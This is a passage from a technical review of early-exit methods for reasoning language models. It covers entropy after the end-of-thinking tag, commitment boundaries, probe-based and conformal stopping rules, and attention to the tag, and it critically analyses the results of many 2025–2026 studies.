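Suppose that after nine paragraphs M is 0.50 and V is 0.010, and the tenth paragraph gives an entropy of 0.30. With α = 0.2, the new mean is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46. The new variance is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.46)² = 0.0131, and the correction raises it to 0.0147. If the threshold δ is 0.001, the model keeps thinking. Even if the entropy stayed at 0.30, the variance would take another 16 paragraphs to fall below the threshold, so a strict threshold can waste a lot of reasoning.

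On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule saved 12% to 22% of tokens without losing accuracy, compared with giving every question the same token limit. Wang and colleagues generated one long trace per question and worked out afterwards where the rule would have stopped it.

The rule fails on questions that the model can't solve, because the entropy never settles and the model uses up its whole budget. The researchers found no savings on the full GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They report savings only after removing the questions that the model didn't end up answering reliably, and a deployed system couldn't do that because it wouldn't know which questions those were.

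The first token can also be misleading, because it is only part of the answer. The entropy of a whole answer equals the entropy of its first token plus the average entropy of each later one. If a model is undecided between 49 and 420, both answers may start with the token "4", which would make EAT zero.

The entropy doesn't have to come from the model doing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the traces of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and could still use the small model's entropy to decide when to stop. They also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to monitor Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on eight AIME problems. Stopping early saved at least a minute on all but one of the problems Claude solved. The proxy models had access only to the text, which must therefore contain much of this signal. This means EAT's success isn't good evidence that the reasoning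 model stores a summary in its hidden states.

### Computing an answer on request

Wang and colleagues also computed the entropy after a line break instead of the tag, at the same points in the same traces. This entropy was noisy and had no clear relationship to accuracy. The contrast with the tag is large in their example plots, but they don't give a score for it.

The likely reason is that the next token after a line break begins another paragraph of reasoning, while the next token after the tag begins the answer. A model that would give the same answer every time may still be about equally likely to begin a paragraph with "So" or "Wait". The comparison therefore doesn't show that the hidden state at the line break lacked information about the answer. Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on states at very similar places predicted correctness well.

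The tag may prompt the model to compute an answer from the trace rather than mark a place where the model has already stored one. Results from older models support this. In the distilled R1 models from early 2025, entropy after the tag tracked accuracy only when the researchers added "The final answer:". For these models, the request for an answer seems to matter more than the tag. The savings on MATH-500 and AIME also come from runs with such a phrase, although newer models did nearly as well without it.

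Probes on the hidden states at the line break and at the inserted tag could test this, but Wang and colleagues used only the model's output probabilities.

### The commitment boundary

If forced answers settle partway through a trace, a researcher can look for the sentence that settled them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence, the researchers inserted the tag and the phrase "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in the first token of its answer. The *commitment boundary* i* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

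Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the i with the largest Δᵢ

The boundary is defined as the largest rise in confidence, so every trace has one, even if confidence climbs steadily from start to finish. The boundary is interesting because of its size. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the median ratio of the largest rise to the second largest was 4.6, while a steady climb would give a ratio close to 1. Scalena and colleagues report this ratio for only one of the three models.

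The boundary comes after 13% to 23% of the trace in gemma-4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. By this measure, a large part of each trace comes after the model has settled on its answer.

How early the boundary falls may depend on what counts as confidence, which the paper defines in two ways. In the main text, pᵢ is the highest probability of any first token. In an appendix, it is the probability of the first token of the *final* answer. The two come apart when a model is confident about an answer that it later abandons. Here is an invented, longer trace for the train question:

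| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 60 | 105 | 95 | 105 | 95 | 95 |
| Confidence in that answer | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability of 95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The boundary is step 1, where the model jumps to the wrong answer, if confidence in any answer counts, but step 4 if only confidence in 95 counts. This ambiguity didn't arise in the AIME traces that the researchers kept for gpt-oss-20b, because cutting at the boundary always reproduced the final answer. It could be more serious for gemma-4 and Qwen3-14B, which more often give confident answers that they later drop. Some of gemma-4's very early boundaries might mark such a guess.

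Other definitions give different results for the same trajectory. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first step at which the forced answer is correct, which is step 2 in the table. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats this only as a sign that the answer is available, and reserves "commitment" for the first step from which every forced answer is correct, which is step 4. It also excludes cases where the model resumed its calculation instead of answering.

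*Concise-9B* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule, but to the model's final answer, whether right or wrong. It forces an answer every 2,048 tokens and looks for the point after which the answer never changes. That point came before the end of thinking in 88% of traces on one set of problems and 83% on another, and within the first 36% of the thinking in half of all traces. This is better evidence that answers often settle early, because it doesn't rely on finding a maximum. But the forced answers are far apart, so a temporary change between two of them would go unnoticed.

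### What the rest of the trace contributes

None of these definitions shows that the steps after the boundary have no effect. *Drop the Act* says this of its own measure, which captures only whether a model keeps writing once its answer is recoverable. The measure doesn't test whether the written steps logically support the answer or caused it.

Scalena and colleagues tested the effect of the text by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. They shifted a percentage of the numbers, chosen at random, by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition they cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted what was left. In the other they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the part after the boundary. The table shows how often the forced answer still matched the original.

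| Numbers corrupted | Corruption before the boundary | Corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Numbers before the boundary clearly matter more, but the comparison is uneven. The first condition removes the later text, where the model may have repeated or rechecked its result, while the second leaves the original calculation intact. Corrupting the early numbers while keeping the rest of the trace would be a fairer test. The second column is also evidence against the researchers' claim that the later steps have little to no influence. At 50% corruption, those steps changed 28% of the answers, so the model uses them when it answers. In an ordinary trace, they may agree with the earlier steps.

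Scalena and colleagues also studied only selected traces. They left out any trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and any in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. These rules should remove most traces that end in a wrong answer. They also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one. In one AIME trace, for example, the final answer was 49 and earlier guesses included 420 and 406. Such overlaps affected 57% of gemma-4's AIME traces. The results therefore describe problems on which reasoning helped a great deal, so a large rise in confidence has to occur somewhere in each trace.

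Within that group, the answer does seem to really change in the steps before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one confident intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. In the median pair of traces for the same problem, 71% of the distinct guesses that appeared in either trace appeared in both.

### Finding the boundary with a probe

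Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to find the boundary from hidden states alone. The probe takes as input the state at the end of the current sentence and a weighted average of the states at recent sentence ends. It predicts whether a forced answer at that point would show no confident guess, a confident guess that later changes, or the final answer. The researchers trained it on MATH-500 and counted it as firing when it predicted "final answer" twice in a row.

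| Model and questions | Detected | Fired early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other datasets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| gemma-4, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| gemma-4, other datasets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
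| Qwen3-14B, other datasets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

The detection rates overstate the probe's accuracy. The paper describes a detection as the probe firing within two steps of the boundary, but detections, early firings and misses add up to about 100% in most rows, so the first column seems to count any firing that isn't early, however late. The delays, which appear to be shares of the trace, are often long. The probe usually detects that the model has settled, but it locates the boundary only roughly.

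The gemma-4 results are also odd, because the probe misses a quarter of the traces on the dataset it was trained on and almost none on the other datasets. An appendix reports much better MATH-500 results for the best gemma-4 probe (95% detected, 5% early and no misses), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A late firing is easier to explain if the probe reads signs that build up in the text after the answer appears, such as repeated results and successful checks. The researchers found that words such as "wait" and "but" open sentences about equally often before and after the boundary, so counting them wouldn't locate it. Comparing the probe with a language model trained on the same text would show how much the hidden states add. The best probes for gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4 also read the final layer, which the answer can't draw on directly.

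### Answers available before the text states them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, directly compared a probe and forced answers with the text of the reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and predicted the model's final choice at each point in a trace in three ways. They used a probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. They forced an answer by inserting the tag and the beginning of an answer field. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace and name the option the model seemed to be leaning toward, or "N/A" if there was no sign of one.

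On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the first steps, while Gemini caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started low and improved gradually. The researchers call reasoning *performative* when a model can already give its final answer but its text doesn't yet reveal it. They measure this by the difference in how fast the accuracy curves rise. A difference of zero means the text reveals the answer at the same pace as it becomes available.

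| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for R1 and much weaker for gpt-oss. Two of R1's MMLU traces illustrate it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe gave more than 90% to R1's final answer from the start. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 at first leaned toward the Python 2 answer. At step 38 it mentioned the difference between the versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

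The gap on easy questions comes partly from the study's design. The researchers told Gemini not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. At the start of an easy question, the reasoning model can recall the answer before it has written anything that favors an option. Forced answers that start near perfect also have little room to improve, so the two curves rise at different rates. The gap therefore shows that the model didn't need the reasoning to answer, but not that it hid a conclusion. In the *Reasoning Theater* summary posted by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, the researchers say that they don't mean to accuse models of deception, and that it may be rational to keep reasoning even when confident if accuracy is all that matters.

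Scalena and colleagues see a disagreement here because they found that model family affects the boundary more than task difficulty does. But they excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, and those questions account for the early answers on MMLU. Both studies could be right about their own samples.

Boppana and colleagues also tried a linear probe on single tokens. Averaged over all positions, it predicted R1's final choice on MMLU with 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and 88% for the probe that combined tokens. So at most positions, the hidden state doesn't seem to hold the final answer in a simple form, even when the model could give it on request. This fits the idea that the model assembles the answer from many positions when it has to answer. However, the same single-token probe had to work everywhere in the trace, and it did slightly better near the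 very end. A probe trained only at the end-of-thinking tag might do much better, but the study doesn't report one.

The smaller distilled R1 models provide the best evidence that forced answers can mislead. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers on MMLU became less accurate at predicting the final choice in the second half of the trace, while the probe's predictions improved. The researchers suggest that the model may base a forced answer too heavily on whatever it was calculating when interrupted. For instance, a model interrupted while examining option C might answer C even though it would have gone on to reject it. A change in the forced answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model's eventual answer was in doubt.

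### Confidence leaps

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *Confidence Leaps in LLMs*, used larger steps and found the same kind of sudden rise as Scalena and colleagues. They split traces into chunks at words such as "Wait" and "However", forced an answer after each chunk and recorded the probabilities of the four options. They focused on traces whose forced answer changed exactly once. When Qwen3-32B switched to the correct answer on GPQA, that answer's probability rose by 0.69 on average. These leaps occurred at almost any point in the trace, so no fixed cutoff would catch them.

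When a model switches to the correct answer, that answer's probability must rise relative to the old one's, so only the size of the rise is informative. The researchers note that large rises happen almost only in switches to the correct answer, and they take this as a sign that confidence tracks accuracy. But they plotted the probability of the correct answer, so a sudden switch from one wrong answer to another would hardly show up, however confident the model became.

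In their worked example, the probability of the correct option jumps when the text names that option, which also suggests a more ordinary explanation than a "moment of insight". The task is to find the activity of a radioactive sample, and Qwen3-32B's trace has 32 chunks. The probability of the correct option, D, is 0.17 after chunk 13 and 0.88 after chunk 14. It rounds to 1 from chunk 15 on. In chunk 14, the model finishes the calculation, gets 6.93, and writes that D, at 3.719, is close. It refines the calculation over the remaining 18 chunks and ends up with values much nearer to 3.719.

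Tikhonov and colleagues used the leaps to build a stopping rule that needs no training. It ends the trace when any option's probability jumps by more than a threshold. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA, the rule saved 31.5% of reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy, but only in the 10.6% of traces that contained a large enough leap. Over all traces, the saving would be roughly 3%. The researchers chose each threshold by its accuracy on the same questions they used to report their results.

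In their most revealing experiment, they gave Qwen3-32B's partial traces to gpt-oss-20b and forced it to answer.

| Text given to gpt-oss-20b | Correct answers | Agreement with Qwen3-32B's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two chunks before the leap | 33% | 36% |
| Up to one chunk before the leap | 42% | 45% |
| Including the chunk with the leap | 71% | 88% |

Letting gpt-oss-20b add 128 tokens of its own reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by 15 points if the text stopped just before the critical chunk, but by only 2 points if the text included that chunk. The researchers conclude that the chunk contains a real insight that another model can use. But it may simply contain the answer, as in the radioactivity example, and a test that removed explicit mentions of the answer would distinguish these explanations. Either way, gpt-oss-20b never had access to Qwen3-32B's hidden states,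 so the information that produced the leap was in the text.

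## Stopping the trace on a probe's score

If a program can detect from a model's hidden states when the model has reached its answer, it should be able to end the trace there without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saved about a fifth of the tokens this way, but they did so by replaying finished traces. Early exit is a harder test of a probe than AUROC because a stopping rule acts on the first score above its threshold, so one misleading score anywhere in a long trace is enough to produce a wrong answer.

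### The stopping loop

Most methods use the same loop. The model writes until it reaches a reading point, such as a blank line or the word "wait", and the probe computes a score from the hidden state there. If the score is below the threshold, the model keeps writing. If it is above, the program inserts the end-of-thinking tag, often followed by "Final answer:", and the model answers from the partial trace. In the train example, a probe might give 0.35 after the first step and 0.92 after the second. With a threshold of 0.9, the model would stop after the second step and answer 95.

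Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, built an early version of this loop for two distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They treat each section between blank lines as a step if it contains "wait" or "but". Because hidden states vary a lot from token to token, they average the final-layer states over the whole step, then compress the average to 256 numbers. A linear probe scores each step, and the rule uses the mean of the last ten scores. The researchers trained separate probes for three things:

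- whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now
- whether the answer it would give now matches the one it would give after the full trace
- whether the current step states an answer without adding anything new

They set the threshold with a procedure called Learn then Test, which starts strict and loosens gradually. For each setting, it counts the mistakes on a calibration set and tests whether the true error rate could still be above a chosen tolerance. It keeps the loosest setting before the first failure. With 100 calibration problems, a tolerance of 10% and a 5% significance level, a setting passes if it makes at most four mistakes. Five mistakes are too many, because a rule with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer almost 6% of the time.

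In one test problem, the correct answer is a remainder of 63. The score for agreement with the final answer jumps from 0.34 at step 37 to 0.72 at step 38, where the trace first reaches 63. It falls to 0.48 while the model rechecks, then rises to 0.99 when the model gets 63 again at step 41. These must be unsmoothed scores, because a ten-step average of probabilities can't move by more than 0.1 in one step. Smoothing protects against a single misleading score, but it also delays the exit. If the five steps before step 37 also scored about 0.34, the smoothed score at step 41 would be only 0.49.

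On 50 held-out problems from the dataset used for training, the probes removed more than half of the thinking tokens with little loss of accuracy, and 60% in the best case. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, they removed at most 20%, and on MATH-500 they did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length. The larger saving is less certain because each of the 50 problems accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

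### An answer that is right and an answer that has settled

The first two probes of Wu and colleagues can call for opposite decisions. This is what each would recommend if it were perfect:

| Answer if stopped now | Answer after the full trace | Correctness probe | Agreement probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stop | Stop |
| Right | Wrong | Stop | Continue |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Continue | Stop |
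| Wrong | Right | Continue | Continue |

*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second row. The question is how many different values can be made by adding parentheses to 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1. The model correctly lists four values, then counts the ways of placing the parentheses instead and answers 14. A perfect correctness probe would stop the trace at 4, but a perfect agreement probe would let it run until the model reached 14.

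The third row covers problems that the model can't solve. A perfect correctness probe never stops on them, so the model uses its whole budget. The agreement probe can stop once the model starts repeating its reasoning, and on GPQA-Diamond it cut the most from long traces and from questions the model got wrong anyway. In tests by Wu and colleagues, unsolvable problems also made the correctness probe overconfident, while the agreement probe mostly kept its errors below the chosen level. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) handles such problems with a separate rule that stops the model when its confidence is no longer rising.

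A perfect agreement probe can save tokens but can't raise accuracy, because it always returns the answer that the full trace would have given. Only a rule that tracks correctness can stop at a correct answer before the model changes it to a wrong one. To measure the possible gain, Song and colleagues inserted the tag after every sentence in traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Accuracy on mathematics and tool-use tasks rose by about 8 points on average, with 72% fewer thinking tokens. This is a generous upper limit, since a long trace provides hundreds of forced answers and just one that is correct by chance counts as a success.

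### Reading at "hmm" and "wait"

*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) can stop the trace only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To label these cue words, the researchers forced an answer just before each one and called the cue safe to stop at if that answer was right. The probe is a small multilayer network that reads the hidden state at the cue word, in two middle layers and the final one. The researchers trained one probe per model on MATH problems and used it unchanged on everything else.

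The table shows accuracy and tokens saved on MATH-500, both in percent. The user sets the confidence level, and a higher level should make the rule more cautious. DEER, an earlier method without a trained probe, forces a trial answer at similar words and stops the trace if the model assigns the answer's tokens a high enough probability.

| Rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B, accuracy | Tokens saved |
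|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 68.0 | – | 91.0 | – |
| LYNX, confidence 0.95 | 76.2 | 35.5 | 90.8 | 22.4 |
| LYNX, confidence 0.80 | 70.2 | 60.1 | 87.0 | 36.4 |
| LYNX, confidence 0.70 | 60.2 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| DEER | 66.8 | 59.8 | 90.6 | 22.1 |

For QwQ-32B, LYNX at 0.95 and DEER differ by only one problem out of 500. For the small model, LYNX is clearly better. The absolute gain is 8.2 points, and the "up to 12 points" in the abstract is the relative change.

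Much of early exit's gain over full traces may come from producing an answer before the trace is cut off. Akgül and colleagues capped every trace at 13,000 tokens and counted a missing answer as wrong. The effect is clearest in another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, which averaged 12,965 tokens on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Early exit raised its accuracy there from 65.0% to 85.5%. Forcing an answer shortly before the cap, without a probe, might have achieved some of the same improvement.

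### What the conformal guarantee covers

LYNX sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a method that turns scores into error bounds without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose the calibration data contain nine safe cues, with probe scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.60. If a tenth safe cue comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks last, below 0.60, is at most one in ten. Stopping at scores of 0.60 or more will catch at least 90% of safe cues on average, however good or bad the probe is.

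This calculation, which comes from Akgül and colleagues, limits how often the rule misses a safe exit, but they present it as a limit on how often an exit gives a wrong answer. Suppose a new set of 100 cues has 20 safe ones and 80 unsafe ones, and a quarter of the unsafe ones score above 0.60. The rule would accept about 18 safe cues and 20 unsafe ones, so more than half of the exits would be wrong.

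The experiments apparently used a different rule from the written formula. Under the formula, a higher confidence level lowers the threshold and causes more exits, but in the results it causes fewer. In the worked examples, the model stops only when the method has ruled out the label "unsafe". One way to get such a rule is to calibrate on unsafe cues. If the highest score among nine unsafe cues is 0.85, a new unsafe cue has at most a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it. A threshold just above 0.85 would therefore accept at most about eight of the 80 unsafe cues. That is much safer, but if the rule accepted eight unsafe cues and only 12 safe ones, 40% of its exits would still be wrong.

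Even a valid limit on the error at each cue doesn't limit the error over the whole trace to the same level, because a trace contains many cues and the model stops at the first one that passes. With a 10% risk at each of ten unsafe cues, the chance of at least one wrong exit is 65% if the errors are independent. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) shows the same problem for networks that can stop at different layers. With L possible exits, each with error rate α, the combined error can reach Lα. The paper's method calibrates on the whole path at once instead of on each exit separately.

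The ranking argument also fails when the new data differ from the calibration data, because a new cue is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Harder problems, for example, might produce more confident-looking wrong answers. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge this risk but accept it so they can reuse one threshold everywhere. At a confidence level of 0.80, QwQ-32B loses 4 points on MATH-500 but 20 points on AIME 2024, or six of the 30 AIME problems.

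*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in a linear probe meant to halt reasoning on questions that have no proper answer. When the questions differed a lot from the training data, the probe often stopped the model on questions that did have one. A rule that tracked words expressing uncertainty was more reliable.

### Detecting the final answer

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, train a probe to recognize when the model's final answer has appeared in the trace, whether or not it is right. This is a form of agreement, in the sense used earlier. A larger Qwen model finds where the reasoning first reaches that answer, and every token from there on gets the label 1. The labeling failed for about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's traces, and these tended to be longer.

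The probe is a copy of the model's last transformer layer with a small classifier on top, so it can attend to all earlier tokens. It makes a prediction at every token, and the model stops when more than half of the last ten predictions exceed 0.7. Nagle and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same Qwen3-8B traces. Dynasor, another method without a trained probe, makes the model answer at regular intervals and stops it after several identical answers in a row. The table gives percentages.

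| Rule | MATH-500, accuracy | Share of trace kept | AIME 2025, accuracy | Share of trace kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 91.1 | 100 | 74.4 | 100 |
| DEER | 79.9 | 52.0 | 21.4 | 67.8 |
| Dynasor | 78.3 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| Thought Calibration, correctness | 90.1 | 93.9 | 65.8 | 81.5 |
| Thought Calibration, agreement | 88.2 | 72.1 | 43.1 | 54.6 |
| TERMINATOR | 90.7 | 45.1 | 69.4 | 70.7 |

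TERMINATOR has a large lead on MATH-500, where it removes more than half of the average trace and loses less than half a point of accuracy. It also cuts the average response time from 33 seconds to 14, including the time to run the probe. On AIME it loses five points, so some of the reasoning it removes there was still useful.

The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show which part of TERMINATOR makes it better. TERMINATOR was trained on about 80,000 traces, including traces for MATH and older AIME problems, while the linear Thought Calibration probes were trained on about 1,000 questions. Nagle and colleagues also tried letting their probe stop the model only at blank lines, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 80.8%. They conclude that the probe needs to decide at every token. But that version kept only 18% of the average trace, so it stopped much earlier, and a higher threshold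 might have recovered much of the loss.

When Nagle and colleagues trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, it tended to stop later rather than too early. A probe trained on code kept 96% of the average trace on GPQA. The probe therefore shortens the trace less on unfamiliar questions, but it also does less harm.

### Rules without a trained probe

ThinkBrake, the method of Song and colleagues, uses the model's own prediction of whether to stop. After each sentence, it compares the probability of the end-of-thinking tag with that of the likeliest other token, and inserts the tag if

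log [ p(likeliest other token) / p(tag) ] ≤ τ

For most models, the researchers set τ to 0.1, so the tag must be at least 90% as likely as its main competitor. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.40 and the tag 0.37, the log ratio is 0.08 and the model stops. If the tag's probability is 0.30 instead, the log ratio is 0.29 and the model continues. The rule therefore stops the model only when it was already close to stopping.

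Stopping this way saves Qwen3-32B 8% of its thinking tokens with no loss of average accuracy over six benchmarks, but it lowers Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76.2% to 62.8%. Song and colleagues argue that the rule isn't stopping too early, because on average it stops later than the best point chosen in hindsight. That average isn't enough to show this, since the rule could stop too late on most problems and too early on the ones it gets wrong.

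Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, force an answer after every step and measure its entropy, averaged over all the answer's tokens. EAT uses only the first token. From 100 example traces, they estimate how entropy is distributed before and after the model settles on an answer. A classical method for detecting sudden changes, called CUSUM, then adds up the evidence:

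Zᵢ = log [ f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ) ]

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

Hᵢ is the entropy after step i, f₀ is the distribution of Hᵢ before the change, and f₁ is its distribution afterwards. The model stops when S reaches a threshold h. If the values of Z are −1.0, 0.8, −1.2, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.4, then S is 0, 0.8, 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.9. With h = 3, the model stops at the sixth step. The isolated confident answer at the second step has no lasting effect because S returns to 0 at the third.

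In theory, if the steps are independent and the model never settles, the average wait before a false alarm is at least eʰ steps. For a threshold of h = 3, this bound is only about 20 steps, so a long trace needs a higher threshold.

Xu and colleagues place the change about a third of the way through the trace on easy problems and just over halfway on hard ones. They describe it as an abrupt shift from exploration to confidence, but their average curve exaggerates the abruptness because they aligned the traces at the steepest drop in entropy before averaging. Defining the commitment boundary as the largest rise in confidence creates a similar problem. The stopping rule reduces Qwen3-14B's token use by 11% over three benchmarks and lowers accuracy from 73.7% to 71.5%.

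Accumulating evidence makes sense because single forced answers are unreliable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied simpler rules to full traces from five models on five benchmarks. The first forced answer with confidence above 0.95 was wrong in 44% of cases. The first three forced answers in a row to agree were wrong in 64%. These figures overstate the harm from stopping, because the models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

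### Results on the same model

Three of the studies tested Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, and two of them also used MATH-500. Accuracy and tokens saved are in percent.

| Study | Rule | Dataset | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, early exit | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and colleagues | TERMINATOR | AIME 2025 | 79.9 | 74.2 | 24 |
| Nagle and colleagues | DEER | AIME 2025 | 79.9 | about 28 | 26 |
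| Xu and colleagues | CUSUM | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 12 |
| Xu and colleagues | DEER | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 8 |
| Song and colleagues | ThinkBrake | AIME 2025 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 6 |
| Nagle and colleagues | TERMINATOR | MATH-500 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 51 |
| Song and colleagues | ThinkBrake | MATH-500 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 8 |

With full traces, the model's accuracy differs between studies by more than ten points on AIME and nearly five on MATH-500. DEER's accuracy on AIME is about 28% in one study and 69% in another, a far larger gap than most between competing methods. Settings such as the token limit, the prompt and the threshold evidently matter a great deal, so the table can't be used to rank the rules. Excluding DEER's result in TERMINATOR's own study, the trained probe saves the most tokens but also loses the most accuracy. There may be no single best stopping signal. *When Does Learning to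 Stop Help?* (2026) reports that in *Conformal Thinking*'s experiments, the most efficient signal depended on how much risk the user accepts.

### Where the answer was at the exit

TERMINATOR's timing shows that its probe responds to the first appearance of the final answer. In 93% of Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 traces, that answer first appears within the first 70% of the text, and TERMINATOR typically stops the trace six or seven tokens later. The minimum is six, because six of the last ten predictions have to be positive. So on these problems, the model usually reaches its conclusion in the written working, long before it would produce the end-of-thinking tag.

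The timing is less exact on harder questions. On GPQA, the probe usually stops the trace after the answer appears, often long after if the answer comes early. On AIME 2025, it tends to stop the trace too soon when the answer arrives in the last fifth, which happens about a third of the time. The probe may not reliably distinguish a final answer from one the model will abandon, since the two can look the same when they first appear.

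Nagle and colleagues also tried a probe that reads each token's final-layer state without attending to earlier tokens, and it scored 10% to 17% lower at detecting when the answer arrives. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that the final answer can't easily be read from most single tokens. The lower score suggests that the model doesn't carry a clear "answer found" signal from token to token, at least in its final layer. The end-of-thinking tag could still be an exception, since this experiment doesn't test it separately.

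These trials also don't show that a good stopping rule needs hidden states, since neither TERMINATOR's nor LYNX's main comparisons include a language model trained to predict the same labels from the text. Like other forced answers, the answers after an early exit don't show how much the tag itself contributed.

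## Attention from the answer to the tag and to the trace

Attention carries information between positions, so the attention weights of the answer tokens seem to directly measure how much the tag contributes. If the tag summarizes the reasoning and the answer uses that summary, the tag should attend to the important parts of the trace, and the answer should attend to the tag. Researchers have measured both, and they disagree about whether the answer draws information from the tag.

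### What attention weights and saliency measure

For the token at position i, an attention head turns scores s(i, j) into weights and uses them to combine value vectors v(j), which it computes from the hidden states:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

output at i = Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j)

A head's attention weights sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Models often put this attention on a token with little content, called an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. In that head, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker that opens the text has the smallest, so the head has almost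 no effect when it attends to the marker.

Suppose a head gives the end-of-thinking tag a weight of 0.9 and a number in the trace a weight of 0.1. If the tag's value vector has length 0.1 and the number's has length 5, the tag contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the number one of length 0.5. Most of the head's output comes from the number, even though the tag would dominate a map of the weights.

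The tag is a plausible sink because it is a delimiter, and *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found that periods, colons and line breaks often act as sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests identifying sinks by looking for tokens with a high attention weight and a small value vector. A sink can still be important to the model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the opening marker can badly damage a model that learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

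Gradient-based *saliency* partly corrects for sinks. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss L, which measures how unlikely the model finds the answer:

saliency(i, j) = a(i, j) × ∂L/∂a(i, j)

The size of the product of an attention weight and its gradient, called its saliency, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.004, while a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.01. But the estimate extrapolates from a tiny change and ignores that a head that loses one source will shift its attention to others.

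### The case for a bottleneck at the tag

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, make the strongest claim for the tag's importance. They argue that the answer barely attends to the reasoning and gets its information through the tag, which they call an information bottleneck and a "summary embedding".

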